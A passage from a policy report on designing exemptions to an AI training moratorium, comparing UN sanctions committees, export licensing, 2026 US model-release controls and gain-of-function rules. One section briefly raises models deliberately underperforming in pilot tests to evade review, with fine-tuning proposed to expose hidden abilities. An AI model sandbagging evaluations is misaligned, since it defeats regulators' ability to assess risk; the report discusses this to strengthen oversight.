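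The same arithmetic applies to dangerous applications, where objections are useful. The table uses an assumed objection rate for each member of 20 per cent for sound applications and 50 per cent for dangerous ones.

| Voting rule | Sound applications approved | Dangerous applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, either can veto | 64% | 25% |
| Fifteen members, any can veto | 4% | 0.003% |
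| Fifteen members, two-thirds must approve | 94% | 15% |
| Fifteen members, simple majority must approve | 99.6% | 50% |

On these made-up figures, the two-thirds rule does better than the two-member council on both counts. Fifteen vetoes stop nearly all dangerous runs, but also nearly all harmless ones. That could be the right choice if the possible harm is large enough, although an outright ban would then be simpler and cheaper to run.

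Governments do not decide independently, and allies tend to object to the same applications, so more sound applications are approved than the formula predicts. If all fifteen members in the 5 per cent example always objected together, 95 per cent of sound applications would be approved. But a large council with allied members provides less protection against dangerous runs than its size suggests. If one member with a veto rejects everything from a rival country, none of that country's applications will be approved, however reasonable the other members are.

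Some bodies have tried to prevent a single member from blocking a decision. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an online supplement to the handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, reports that a few UN sanctions committees have used "negative consensus". Under this rule, a decision takes effect unless every member rejects it. Using it for exemptions would be reckless, because the applicant's own government could get any application approved by supporting it.

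A reversed veto makes more sense for stopping a run already under way. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring UN sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. An AI exemption could likewise lapse after a serious complaint unless the council voted to continue it. This would give each power a reliable way to stop a dangerous run, but each could also use it to harass a rival's developers.

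Governments that lose under such a rule may also retaliate elsewhere. After the sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, Security Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees in 2026. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the dispute had lasted eight months by August, the longest such delay in the Council's history. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the decision on Iran.

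### The UN sanctions committees

The UN's sanctions committees are the closest working example of a group of rival governments that grants exemptions one by one. Each committee includes all 15 members of the Security Council. In the Council itself only the five permanent members have a veto, but the committees decide by consensus, so all 15 have one, as Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) explains. To save time, they often use a written "no-objection procedure". The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of its Work* (2023), which govern its Haiti sanctions committee, describe how this works:

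1. The chair sends a proposed decision to all the members.
2. Members have five working days to object in writing. The chair can shorten this in urgent cases, usually to no less than two days.
3. If nobody objects, the committee adopts the decision without a meeting.
4. A member that wants more time can place a hold on the decision. Other members can add their own.
5. After six months the decision takes effect, unless a member that placed a hold has objected. In extraordinary circumstances the committee can allow up to three more months.

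If a member objects, the chair can look for a compromise or refer the matter to the Security Council. The guidelines do not require reasons for a hold or an objection, so a member can delay an application for six months, and sometimes nine, without identifying a problem with it.

In February 2026, for example, the UN Security Council's sanctions committee for North Korea unanimously approved exemptions for 17 humanitarian projects that had been pending since the first half of 2025, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale's *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (2026). The aid included nutrition supplies, medical equipment and water purification systems. Dhaka Tribune's *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026) reported that the United States had blocked the approvals for months.

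The committee had exempted all 17 projects before, and they were waiting for extensions, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea*. The article put the delay at about nine months, and exemptions normally last nine months. Each renewal also gives every member another chance to object. In the two-member example above, only 26 per cent of sound projects would survive a first application and two renewals.

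Other governments use holds too. In December 2025 the United States asked the same committee to sanction seven ships, and China and Russia apparently placed a hold on the request until mid-June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A wider dispute over leadership left the committee without a chair from January 2026, but it still approved the 17 aid projects in February. Agreement among the members evidently mattered more than having a chair.

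Approvals have remained rare. In September 2026 the committee allowed a US nonprofit to send medical equipment for North Korean children with developmental disabilities. *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026) reports that this was the first humanitarian exemption the committee had confirmed in four months. Approvals may be rare partly because few organisations applied.

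The no-objection procedure is worth adapting for AI exemptions. Unlike the deemed approval in the earlier treaty draft, it could follow expert review of the application, so silence would mean only that no government disputed the experts' advice. Holds would need tighter limits. A single government might be allowed to hold an application for 30 days if it gave written reasons, and for longer only if a second government supported it. A government could still object outright, but it would have to do so openly.

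### Why the Security Council created a standing exemption

The Security Council has since dropped case-by-case approval for much humanitarian work. Its asset freezes, which forbid providing money or other resources to people and organisations on a sanctions list, were also delaying aid. Relief agencies often have to pay taxes, rent or port fees to the authorities that control an area, and the exemptions varied from one set of sanctions to another. Banks sometimes refused lawful payments as a precaution.

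In December 2022, the Council adopted Resolution 2664, which created a single exemption from these freezes across its sanctions. HLS PILAC's *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) explains that the exemption permits the payments, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or other basic needs, and that states may no longer treat them as violations. Organisations do not have to apply for the exemption, which covers UN bodies, international organisations, certain humanitarian organisations, and non-governmental groups that take part in UN-coordinated relief.

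The North Korean projects still had to wait because the resolution lifts only the asset freeze. Anyone who wants to send goods that another measure bans still needs the committee's approval, according to the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018, updated 2023). The carve-outs in the November draft have the same weakness, since they lift the training cap but not the limits on research.

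The resolution also moves much of the checking to after the event, with the committees now monitoring whether anyone diverts the aid. This is reasonable for food and medicine, because losing one shipment does limited damage. It would be much riskier for AI, where a single wrongly exempted training run could produce a dangerous model that others then copy. A standing exemption would therefore suit only kinds of training that experts could recognise in advance as low-risk.

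## General authorisations and case-by-case licences

A moratorium could permit training runs through general authorisations or case-by-case licences. A general authorisation covers any developer that meets published conditions, while a licence covers one applicant and one run. The Security Council's standing exemption for aid is a general authorisation, while the exemptions granted by its North Korea sanctions committee are closer to licences. Export control regimes have used both for decades, along with several mixtures.

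### Exceptions, validated customers and presumptions

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. It calls its general authorisations "licence exceptions", and each one specifies the goods, destinations and users it covers. The exporter decides whether a shipment fits, sends it without asking for approval, and keeps records for five years in case officials want to see them. This saves time, but an exporter that misreads the conditions has broken the law.

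A 2023 exception for certain AI chips required exporters to notify the Bureau before shipping to some destinations. The Bureau then had 25 days to demand a licence application instead.

Under the validated end-user programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews a foreign company once instead of reviewing each shipment, and suppliers can then send the company listed goods without individual licences. Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers used this route to equip their factories in China. According to the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, officials came to see the arrangement as a loophole and revoked the Chinese authorisations in September 2025. The factories now need licences.

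When a licence is necessary, the Bureau often announces a presumption of approval or denial. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the application unless it finds a specific reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case is different. American officials use "case-by-case review" for applications with neither presumption, although the Bureau decides all three kinds individually.

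An authority's presumption for or against approval can matter more than its procedure. The Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences, or roughly 44 a month over four years, for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. In the last nine months of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security granted 16, or fewer than two a month. An AI authority could change how often it approves applications just as sharply without amending any rule, so it should have to publish its presumptions and explain any change.

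### Four departments and ninety days

Commerce shares the review of licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995 as *Administration of Export Controls*:

1. Within 9 days of registering an application, Commerce checks it, asks for anything missing and refers it to the other departments.
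2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the legal basis.
3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote within 11 days.
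5. The losing side has 5 days to appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries, which has another 11 days.
6. A department that still disagrees has 5 days to appeal to the President.

These periods add up to exactly 90 days, which is the order's overall limit for settling an application or referring it to the President.

A department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection. Unlike under the deemed approval in the earlier treaty draft, the applicant still has to wait for Commerce to decide. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign later ones. An official with a weak objection will probably not want to take it that far. The UN sanctions committees lack this check on weak objections, because any member can place a hold without giving reasons.

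The same steps would suit AI exemptions, with technical reviewers replacing some of the departments. But a review can take longer than the official limit, because the clock stops while the applicant supplies information, while officials check a foreign recipient, and during consultations with other governments. Congress wrote the timelines into law in 2018, as CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains, but the original order gave applicants no right to enforce them.

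### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 in 2024. The bureau's report gives no overall approval rate. In fiscal 2023 it approved 85 per cent of nearly 38,000 applications and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, by the semiconductor industry's count.

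The Bureau points out that 62 days is well under the 90-day benchmark, even with a 43-day government shutdown that year. But in a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics cited reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely, and noted that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff.

Both accounts could be true, because an average of completed cases leaves out pending ones. An office that answers 90 easy applications in 40 days each and never answers ten hard ones can report an average of 40 days. An AI authority should therefore also publish how many applications are pending and how long each has been waiting.

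Most of the Bureau's checks on recipients come after export. Of the 1,840 it completed in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before it decided on a licence. Checks after export work fairly well for a machine that stays in a factory, but less well for a model that a developer can copy.

### Registration and audits in the UK

Britain's open general export licences are also available to anyone who meets published conditions, but exporters usually have to register first. They then keep records, which government inspectors audit later. An exporter that breaks the conditions can lose the right to use the licence.

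For AI, registration would be worth the small extra burden. An inspector who found an unregistered run above the training cap would know at once that it was a violation. With American-style exceptions, the developer could choose an exception afterwards and claim to have been relying on it.

Exports that fit no general licence usually need a standard individual one. The UK government made 10,921 decisions on these in 2025, 4 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary*. In the first quarter of 2026, officials closed 66 per cent of the applications in their new computer system within 20 working days and 92 per cent within 60. The government acknowledged in its annual report that its performance in 2025 as a whole fell short of its published targets, though it improved in the second half.

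Britain also issues open individual licences, which let one named exporter make many shipments after a single review. A similar licence would suit a safety laboratory that planned fifty variations on one fine-tuning experiment.

### The 2026 rule on chip exports to China

In January 2026, the United States loosened a near-ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The change applies only if the exporter meets a list of conditions, including these:

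- American customers must already be able to buy the chip, and the exports must not delay their orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- Total processing power exported to China and Macau must not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same product.
- The chips must not be for military or weapons use, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.
- An independent US laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment.

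The Bureau reviews an application without the required certification under a presumption of denial. If an application meets every condition, the Bureau reviews it without that presumption but can still refuse it. This combination of fixed conditions and case-by-case review is probably the most useful precedent for training exemptions. A developer could qualify for a neutral review by meeting conditions that officials can check quickly, leaving reviewers more time for the harder question of whether the run is safe. An authority could also adopt the limit on total volume by capping the FLOP it exempts each year, so that many individually reasonable exemptions did not together have the effect of raising the training cap.

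From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved the export of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But few of them seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing had been slow to allow imports, and by November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed chips from the H200's family to China.

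Reuters also reported that four of the buyers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links. The chip rule excludes military users, but it relies on the Commerce Department's definitions, which differ from the Pentagon's. Several governments applying the same AI exemption would need to agree on definitions of terms such as "medical model".

The case-by-case review may also have been less independent than the procedure implies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays reporting by The Information that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 exports quickly, sometimes over other departments' objections. Overruling a department is not in itself improper, since the 1995 order allows it and lets the department appeal. But Nvidia had also agreed to give the government 25 per cent of its revenue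 from these sales, so the government earned money from each sale it licensed. An AI authority should charge at most a flat fee, whether or not it grants the exemption.

### Control over model releases without published rules

In 2026 the US government also began to influence when companies could release their most capable models. This shows what happens when a government controls access without published conditions or a formal application, although it is not a precedent for permission to train because it concerns finished models.

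Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not define this term, and a classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

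Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown of both models (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026, summarising an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein). Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

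*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Critics in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and apparently began when Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards.

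OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad release the "green light". A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was dictating who got access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

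In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June. The government had still not published its framework by October, and in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

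The GPT-5.6 case fits the label of a case-by-case licence fairly well, since a company waited for a government answer before a full launch. But a licence normally involves an application and a decision that the applicant can read. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the June order sets no deadlines for the government's response and gives developers few ways to contest a designation. The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Leaving them out is in effect a general authorisation with no conditions.

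A moratorium authority without published rules would probably end up in the same position. Developers could not tell whether their runs qualified for an exemption, and would have to keep on good terms with officials instead. Conner recommends that Congress give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### Which training runs could qualify in advance

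A general authorisation needs conditions that an inspector can check without judging how dangerous the model is. Two engineers who read the same records should agree on whether a condition has been met. They could agree on "trained only on satellite and weather-station data", but might not on "beneficial" or "low-risk". Other workable conditions are a limit on FLOP, an approved facility, a ban on releasing the model's parameters, and a list of permitted training methods.

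The authority also has to judge the class by the worst run that its conditions would allow. Suppose a class covers 320 runs a year and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^320 ≈ 27%

A risk that looks acceptable for one licence may be far too high for a whole class of runs under a general authorisation. The table shows a plausible way to divide runs above the training cap between general authorisations and case-by-case licences.

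| Proposed run | Route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model trained only on measurements and simulations | General authorisation | Inspectors can sample the data, and the model learns no language or code |
| Repeat of a licensed run with newer data of the same kind | General authorisation | Reviewers have already assessed the design |
| Medical model trained partly on general text | Licence | The model could do much besides medicine |
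| Model that designs proteins or chemicals | Licence | A narrow model could still help someone make a weapon |
| Model trained to deceive, for safety research | Licence | The experiment creates the danger it studies |
| Large reinforcement learning run on AI research tasks | Licence, with a strong presumption of denial | The run builds the ability that the moratorium is supposed to hold back |

Small fine-tuning experiments on existing models could have their own general authorisation if the counting rule put them over a cap. The conditions might include a low ceiling on added FLOP and a ban on releasing the resulting model.

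Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples every year. If so, the authority would have to lower any FLOP ceiling or reconsider the class every year.

As in the validated end-user programme, the authority could also approve a data centre's security and monitoring once, so that each later application dealt only with the training run. This approval should not let the developer decide for itself what to train, because a secure facility can produce a dangerous model.

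General authorisations would also reduce the number of votes. If the United States and China both had to accept every exemption, a class of 320 runs would need one agreement instead of 320, giving either government fewer chances to stall. Both governments should examine an agreement for a whole class much more carefully than they would one for a single run.

### Splitting and relabelling

Developers have a reason to make their projects fit whichever route is easier. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that developers can structure computation to stay "under a threshold", or avoid it with later training that uses little computing power but changes what a model can do.

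Under the caps in the November 2025 draft, a developer that wanted a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could pre-train a model with just under 10^24 FLOP, then continue with twenty post-training runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each. Each run would be below its cap, though the total would be almost three times the main cap. Inspectors would have to approve each run and might notice the pattern, but the draft does not seem to require them to add up the compute across runs.

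One remedy is to count everything that a developer and its affiliates have added to a model since a fixed date, leaving out the original training of a public model. This is better than counting all the training in the model's history, which would put even a short experiment on DeepSeek-R1 over the cap. The rule would include affiliates because a company could otherwise split the training among its subsidiaries. Export controls face the same problem, and in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended some of its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended that rule two months later as part of a trade truce with China.

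A developer could also split training in parallel, by training several models on different subjects, each below the ceiling, and combining them into one system. It could also leave computation out of the count, for example by reporting as inference the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The authority should therefore treat models built to be combined as one model, and count the computation used to produce training data.

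A company could relabel a training run without changing it, for example by calling a general-purpose model "medical" because a third of its training text came from medical journals. A condition on the data as a whole would prevent this more reliably than a condition on the stated purpose, because inspectors can take random samples of the data. The developer could still train a genuine medical model and later adapt it for something else, so the authorisation's conditions should also apply to later changes and transfers. The chip rule has a condition of this sort. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Bureau of Industry and Security's agreement.

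Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If *G* is what a developer gains by using the wrong route, *q* the chance that an audit catches it, and *F* the penalty, the authority needs:

*qF* > *G*

If auditors examine one registration in five and detect every violation in those they examine, a developer that gains $10 million by avoiding review should face a penalty of more than $50 million. Fines of that size are realistic, since the Bureau fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in 2026. But a fine cannot undo the copying of a model. The authority should therefore require a licence where one mislabelled run could do severe harm, however good its audits are.

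### How many reviewers each system needs

Suppose developers file 400 applications a year and each takes 25 days of a reviewer's time. The authority then needs 10,000 reviewer-days a year, or about 45 full-time reviewers working about 220 days each. If a general authorisation covers 80 per cent of the runs, 80 applications remain, which need 2,000 reviewer-days, or about nine reviewers.

This estimate is too optimistic, because the runs that no longer need case-by-case review are the easy ones. An average of 25 days could mean 15 days for each of the 320 easy applications and 65 for each of the 80 hard ones. In that case, the hard ones would still need 5,200 days of work, or about 24 reviewers. Auditing a fifth of the registered runs, at five days each, would require one or two more reviewers.

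On those figures, the general authorisation saves a little under half the staff instead of four-fifths. That saving is still worthwhile because few people can assess a frontier training run, and AI companies can pay them far more than a public body can. But an authority that budgeted for nine reviewers would have a backlog within months, consisting entirely of its most dangerous applications.

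## What an applicant must file and prove

If no general authorisation covers a run, its developer must apply for a licence. The application must describe the run in enough detail for an inspector to recognise it later, and give evidence that the run deserves an exemption. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP, and the technical body could ask for more. Their list omits the run's purpose, the model's expected abilities and the developer's plans for the finished model, all of which matter for an exemption.

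### The application file

In an invented example of a fuller file, a public health institute wants to train a model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases. The training cap is 10^24 FLOP. The planned model has 50 billion parameters and would train on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap.

The institute assumes that each H100-equivalent will reach 40 per cent of its rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. To finish in 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, it needs this many chips:

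3 × 10^24 / (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 1,460

That is about 91 times the hardware that the November 2025 draft allows outside monitored facilities.

| Item | What the file should contain | The institute's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The problem, and who will use the model | Diagnosis of rare diseases in public hospitals |
| FLOP | An estimate and a ceiling, including restarts | Ceiling of 3 × 10^24 |
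| Chips and site | Number, type, location and dates | 1,460 H100-equivalents at a national computing centre for 60 days |
| Code and data | All code, supervised access to all data, and any changes the developer may want to make during the run | 1 trillion tokens of medical records and journals, 9 trillion of general text |
| Expected capabilities | A forecast, with test results from smaller models | Specialist-level diagnosis; otherwise similar to public models |
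| Security | Who can reach the model, and how the site keeps others out | Twelve named staff; no internet connection |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Who gets copies, and who may train the model further | No copies leave the site; hospitals send in questions |
| Stopping plan | Results that would halt the run, and who can halt it | Tests after each 10^24 FLOP; the security chief or an inspector can stop it |

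The licence should cap total FLOP as well as the number of chips and days. If the institute's engineers raised the chips' efficiency from 40 to 55 per cent, the same hardware could do 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days. The cap should also cover experiments. Scher and colleagues count large searches for the best training settings as training if they update a model's parameters.

Engineers often have to adjust a long training run when it becomes unstable. Under the November draft, the technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one it made. Without advance approval, the institute would have to either break its licence or leave 1,460 chips idle while it waited for a decision.

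### The tests and the burden of proof

An authority could require an applicant to pass five tests:

- **Necessity:** the purpose is important, and the run would serve it.
- **No adequate alternative:** an existing model, further training of one, or a method without AI would not do the job.
- **Smallest sufficient scale:** a run with fewer FLOP would not be enough.
- **Acceptable risk:** the chance and severity of harm are low enough, given the precautions.
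- **Shared benefit:** people outside the developer's company or country would gain too.

The applicant should have to prove all five, because it is asking for an exception to a ban and knows the most about the training run. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the authority should refuse the exemption.

The test for alternatives needs a small adjustment, since nobody can prove that no alternative exists. The applicant could show that it had tried the obvious alternatives and report the results. If a reviewer still thought another method would work, the reviewer would have to name it and explain why. The parties to the ozone treaty also look for feasible alternatives before they exempt uses of the pesticide methyl bromide.

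Proof of benefit can be less rigorous than proof of safety. If the institute's model turns out to be mediocre, the main loss is money and computing time, but a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in the decision.

### Why a safety case is hard to make before training

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer can argue that a finished model lacks dangerous abilities and cite tests, or that security and monitoring would contain it even if it had them, but the developer cannot test a model before training it.

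Developers can forecast a new model's average error in predicting text fairly well from smaller runs. Specific abilities are harder to forecast, partly because a modest improvement at each step of a task can make a model much more likely to complete the whole task. Suppose a harmful task takes ten steps. A small pilot model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the task about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). If the full model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

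Tests of the finished model also have limits. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no dangerous result, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a model gives dangerous help less than once in 100,000 attempts, they would need about 300,000 trials without a dangerous result.

AI Futures Project argues that risk still has to be forecast, because testing afterwards is no use if a single failure is irreversible. Under its proposal, several outside assessors would have the same access as a company's employees. They would estimate the risk over a set future period, and the regulator would combine their estimates in a weighted average. The group admits that this relies on competent assessors, and that companies would pressure them to report low risks. A single exempted run should be easier to assess than a whole company,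 because the run's data, site and FLOP ceiling are fixed in advance.

A developer might also make its pilot models perform badly on purpose. To check for this in tests of AI research ability, AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks, which may bring out hidden abilities. Reviewers could do the same when testing pilot models in other dangerous fields.

The safety case should depend more on precautions than on the forecast, which may be wrong. AI Futures Project wants companies to have a plan in case "the next training run ends up more capable than expected", and managers who can be relied on to follow it. An authority could also release the FLOP in stages. The health institute might train to 10^24 FLOP, as any approved developer could, then stop for tests and continue only if the results matched its forecast. Reviewers should leave a margin, because a model's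 scores often improve towards the end of training, when developers make smaller adjustments to its parameters.

### Exceptions to the gain-of-function pause

The United States has tried several versions of these tests on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger traits. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It required researchers on government contracts to stop and asked those with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

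The head of the funding agency could grant an exception by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". In a list of questions and answers, the U.S. Government (2014) described the procedure:

1. The researcher contacted the official who managed the grant or contract.
2. Agency staff considered whether the pause covered the experiment and, if so, whether it might meet the test.
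3. If they thought it might, they referred it to the head of the agency for a decision.
4. Staff told the researcher the result.

The government promised to decide quickly but set no deadline. Staff could also end a request at the second step, before it reached anyone with the power to grant it. The test covered only urgency and necessity, so an official could approve a very dangerous experiment without finding that its benefits outweighed its risks or that no safer method would work.

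The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might be affected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The final count was 21 projects. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* cites Francis Collins, then the NIH director, as saying that ten of them, on influenza or MERS, received exceptions over the following years. One exempted project aimed to make a version of MERS that infected mice more easily, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*.

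Officials granted exceptions to nearly half the projects, which suggests that they read "urgently necessary" fairly generously, although the agencies may also have paused some projects that had a strong case from the start. The government expected the pause to last 12 months, but it lasted more than three years. Collins said the other 11 studies were "probably obsolete" by then, and that researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to apply again.

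### The 2017 framework and its four projects

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, replaced the pause in December 2017 with a review of individual proposals. It covered work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The review had eight criteria, listed in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency:

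- Independent experts find the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen could credibly cause a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No feasible and equally effective method would be less risky.
- The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond to accidents.
- They will communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
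- The research is ethically justifiable.

This was a much fuller test than urgency, but "equally effective" is too generous to applicants for an AI exemption. If fine-tuning a public model worked 98 per cent as well as a new training run, an applicant could truthfully say no equally effective alternative existed. "Adequate for the stated purpose" would be a better standard, provided the applicant had to define "adequate" before seeing the results.

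The department had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022. Two were projects covered by the 2014 pause, and both received approval to continue. Reviewers found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods outside the framework's scope. By July 2025 the department had reviewed four proposals, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three had gone ahead with changes, and the other received no funding.

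NIH was meanwhile supporting about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved pathogens and toxins covered by a related policy. Most of this work probably did not make a pathogen more dangerous. But the funding agency chose which proposals to send for review, and the department never defined the key phrase "reasonably anticipated". An AI authority should decide for itself whether a run needs an exemption, because a strict test does little if the body that wants the work to go ahead also decides when the test applies.

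### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

A broader oversight policy was to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. In June, NIH suspended funding for the affected projects. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

The US policy on high-risk pathogen research came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new rules, forty projects that had stopped in 2025 would stay on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

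*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A single review board examines borderline proposals, but only to confirm that they fall outside the ban. In 2014, an urgent need could justify an exception, but under the 2026 policy a declared emergency or critical national-security need can only shorten the board's target review time from 90 days to 30.

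Some of the paperwork would suit AI exemptions well. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work might fall under the ban, and an official at the institution certifies under penalty of law that the application is truthful. If the work is borderline, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts write a short analysis of risks and benefits. They prepare the full assessment and safety plan only if the agency is considering the project for funding. An AI authority could likewise ask for a few pages first and reject hopeless applications before the applicant assembles terabytes of data for inspection.

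The board may also audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project is not covered. Without these audits, the easiest way to avoid a demanding test would be to claim that it did not apply. An institution that makes a false statement can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy covers outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which is clearer than the undefined phrase used in 2017 but still leaves much to judgement. A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh the benefits for vaccines and treatments, even though the main text describes a ban. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society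 for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, and the longer period ends in January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review system are in place, so researchers with harmless projects may already have waited about a year and a half. A moratorium should not take effect before its application form and reviewers are ready, unless the danger is immediate.

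### The London Protocol's test for legitimate science

The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping waste at sea, offers a different test. Some companies and scientists wanted to add iron to the ocean so that plankton would grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008 the parties to the protocol and to the older London Convention agreed that states should allow this only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for judging proposals.

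Under the framework, a national authority first considers whether a project is proper science. The project must be able to add to scientific knowledge, use suitable methods and undergo peer review. Commercial interests must not influence its design or results, nobody may profit directly from it, and the researchers must commit to publishing their findings. If the project passes, the authority assesses the site, the likely exposure and effects, and the plans to limit and monitor harm. It should reject the proposal or send it back if the risks or uncertainties are too high.

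The framework is not legally binding. In 2013 the parties adopted an amendment that would put similar rules into the treaty and allow them to cover other kinds of marine geoengineering, but too few states have accepted it for it to take effect.

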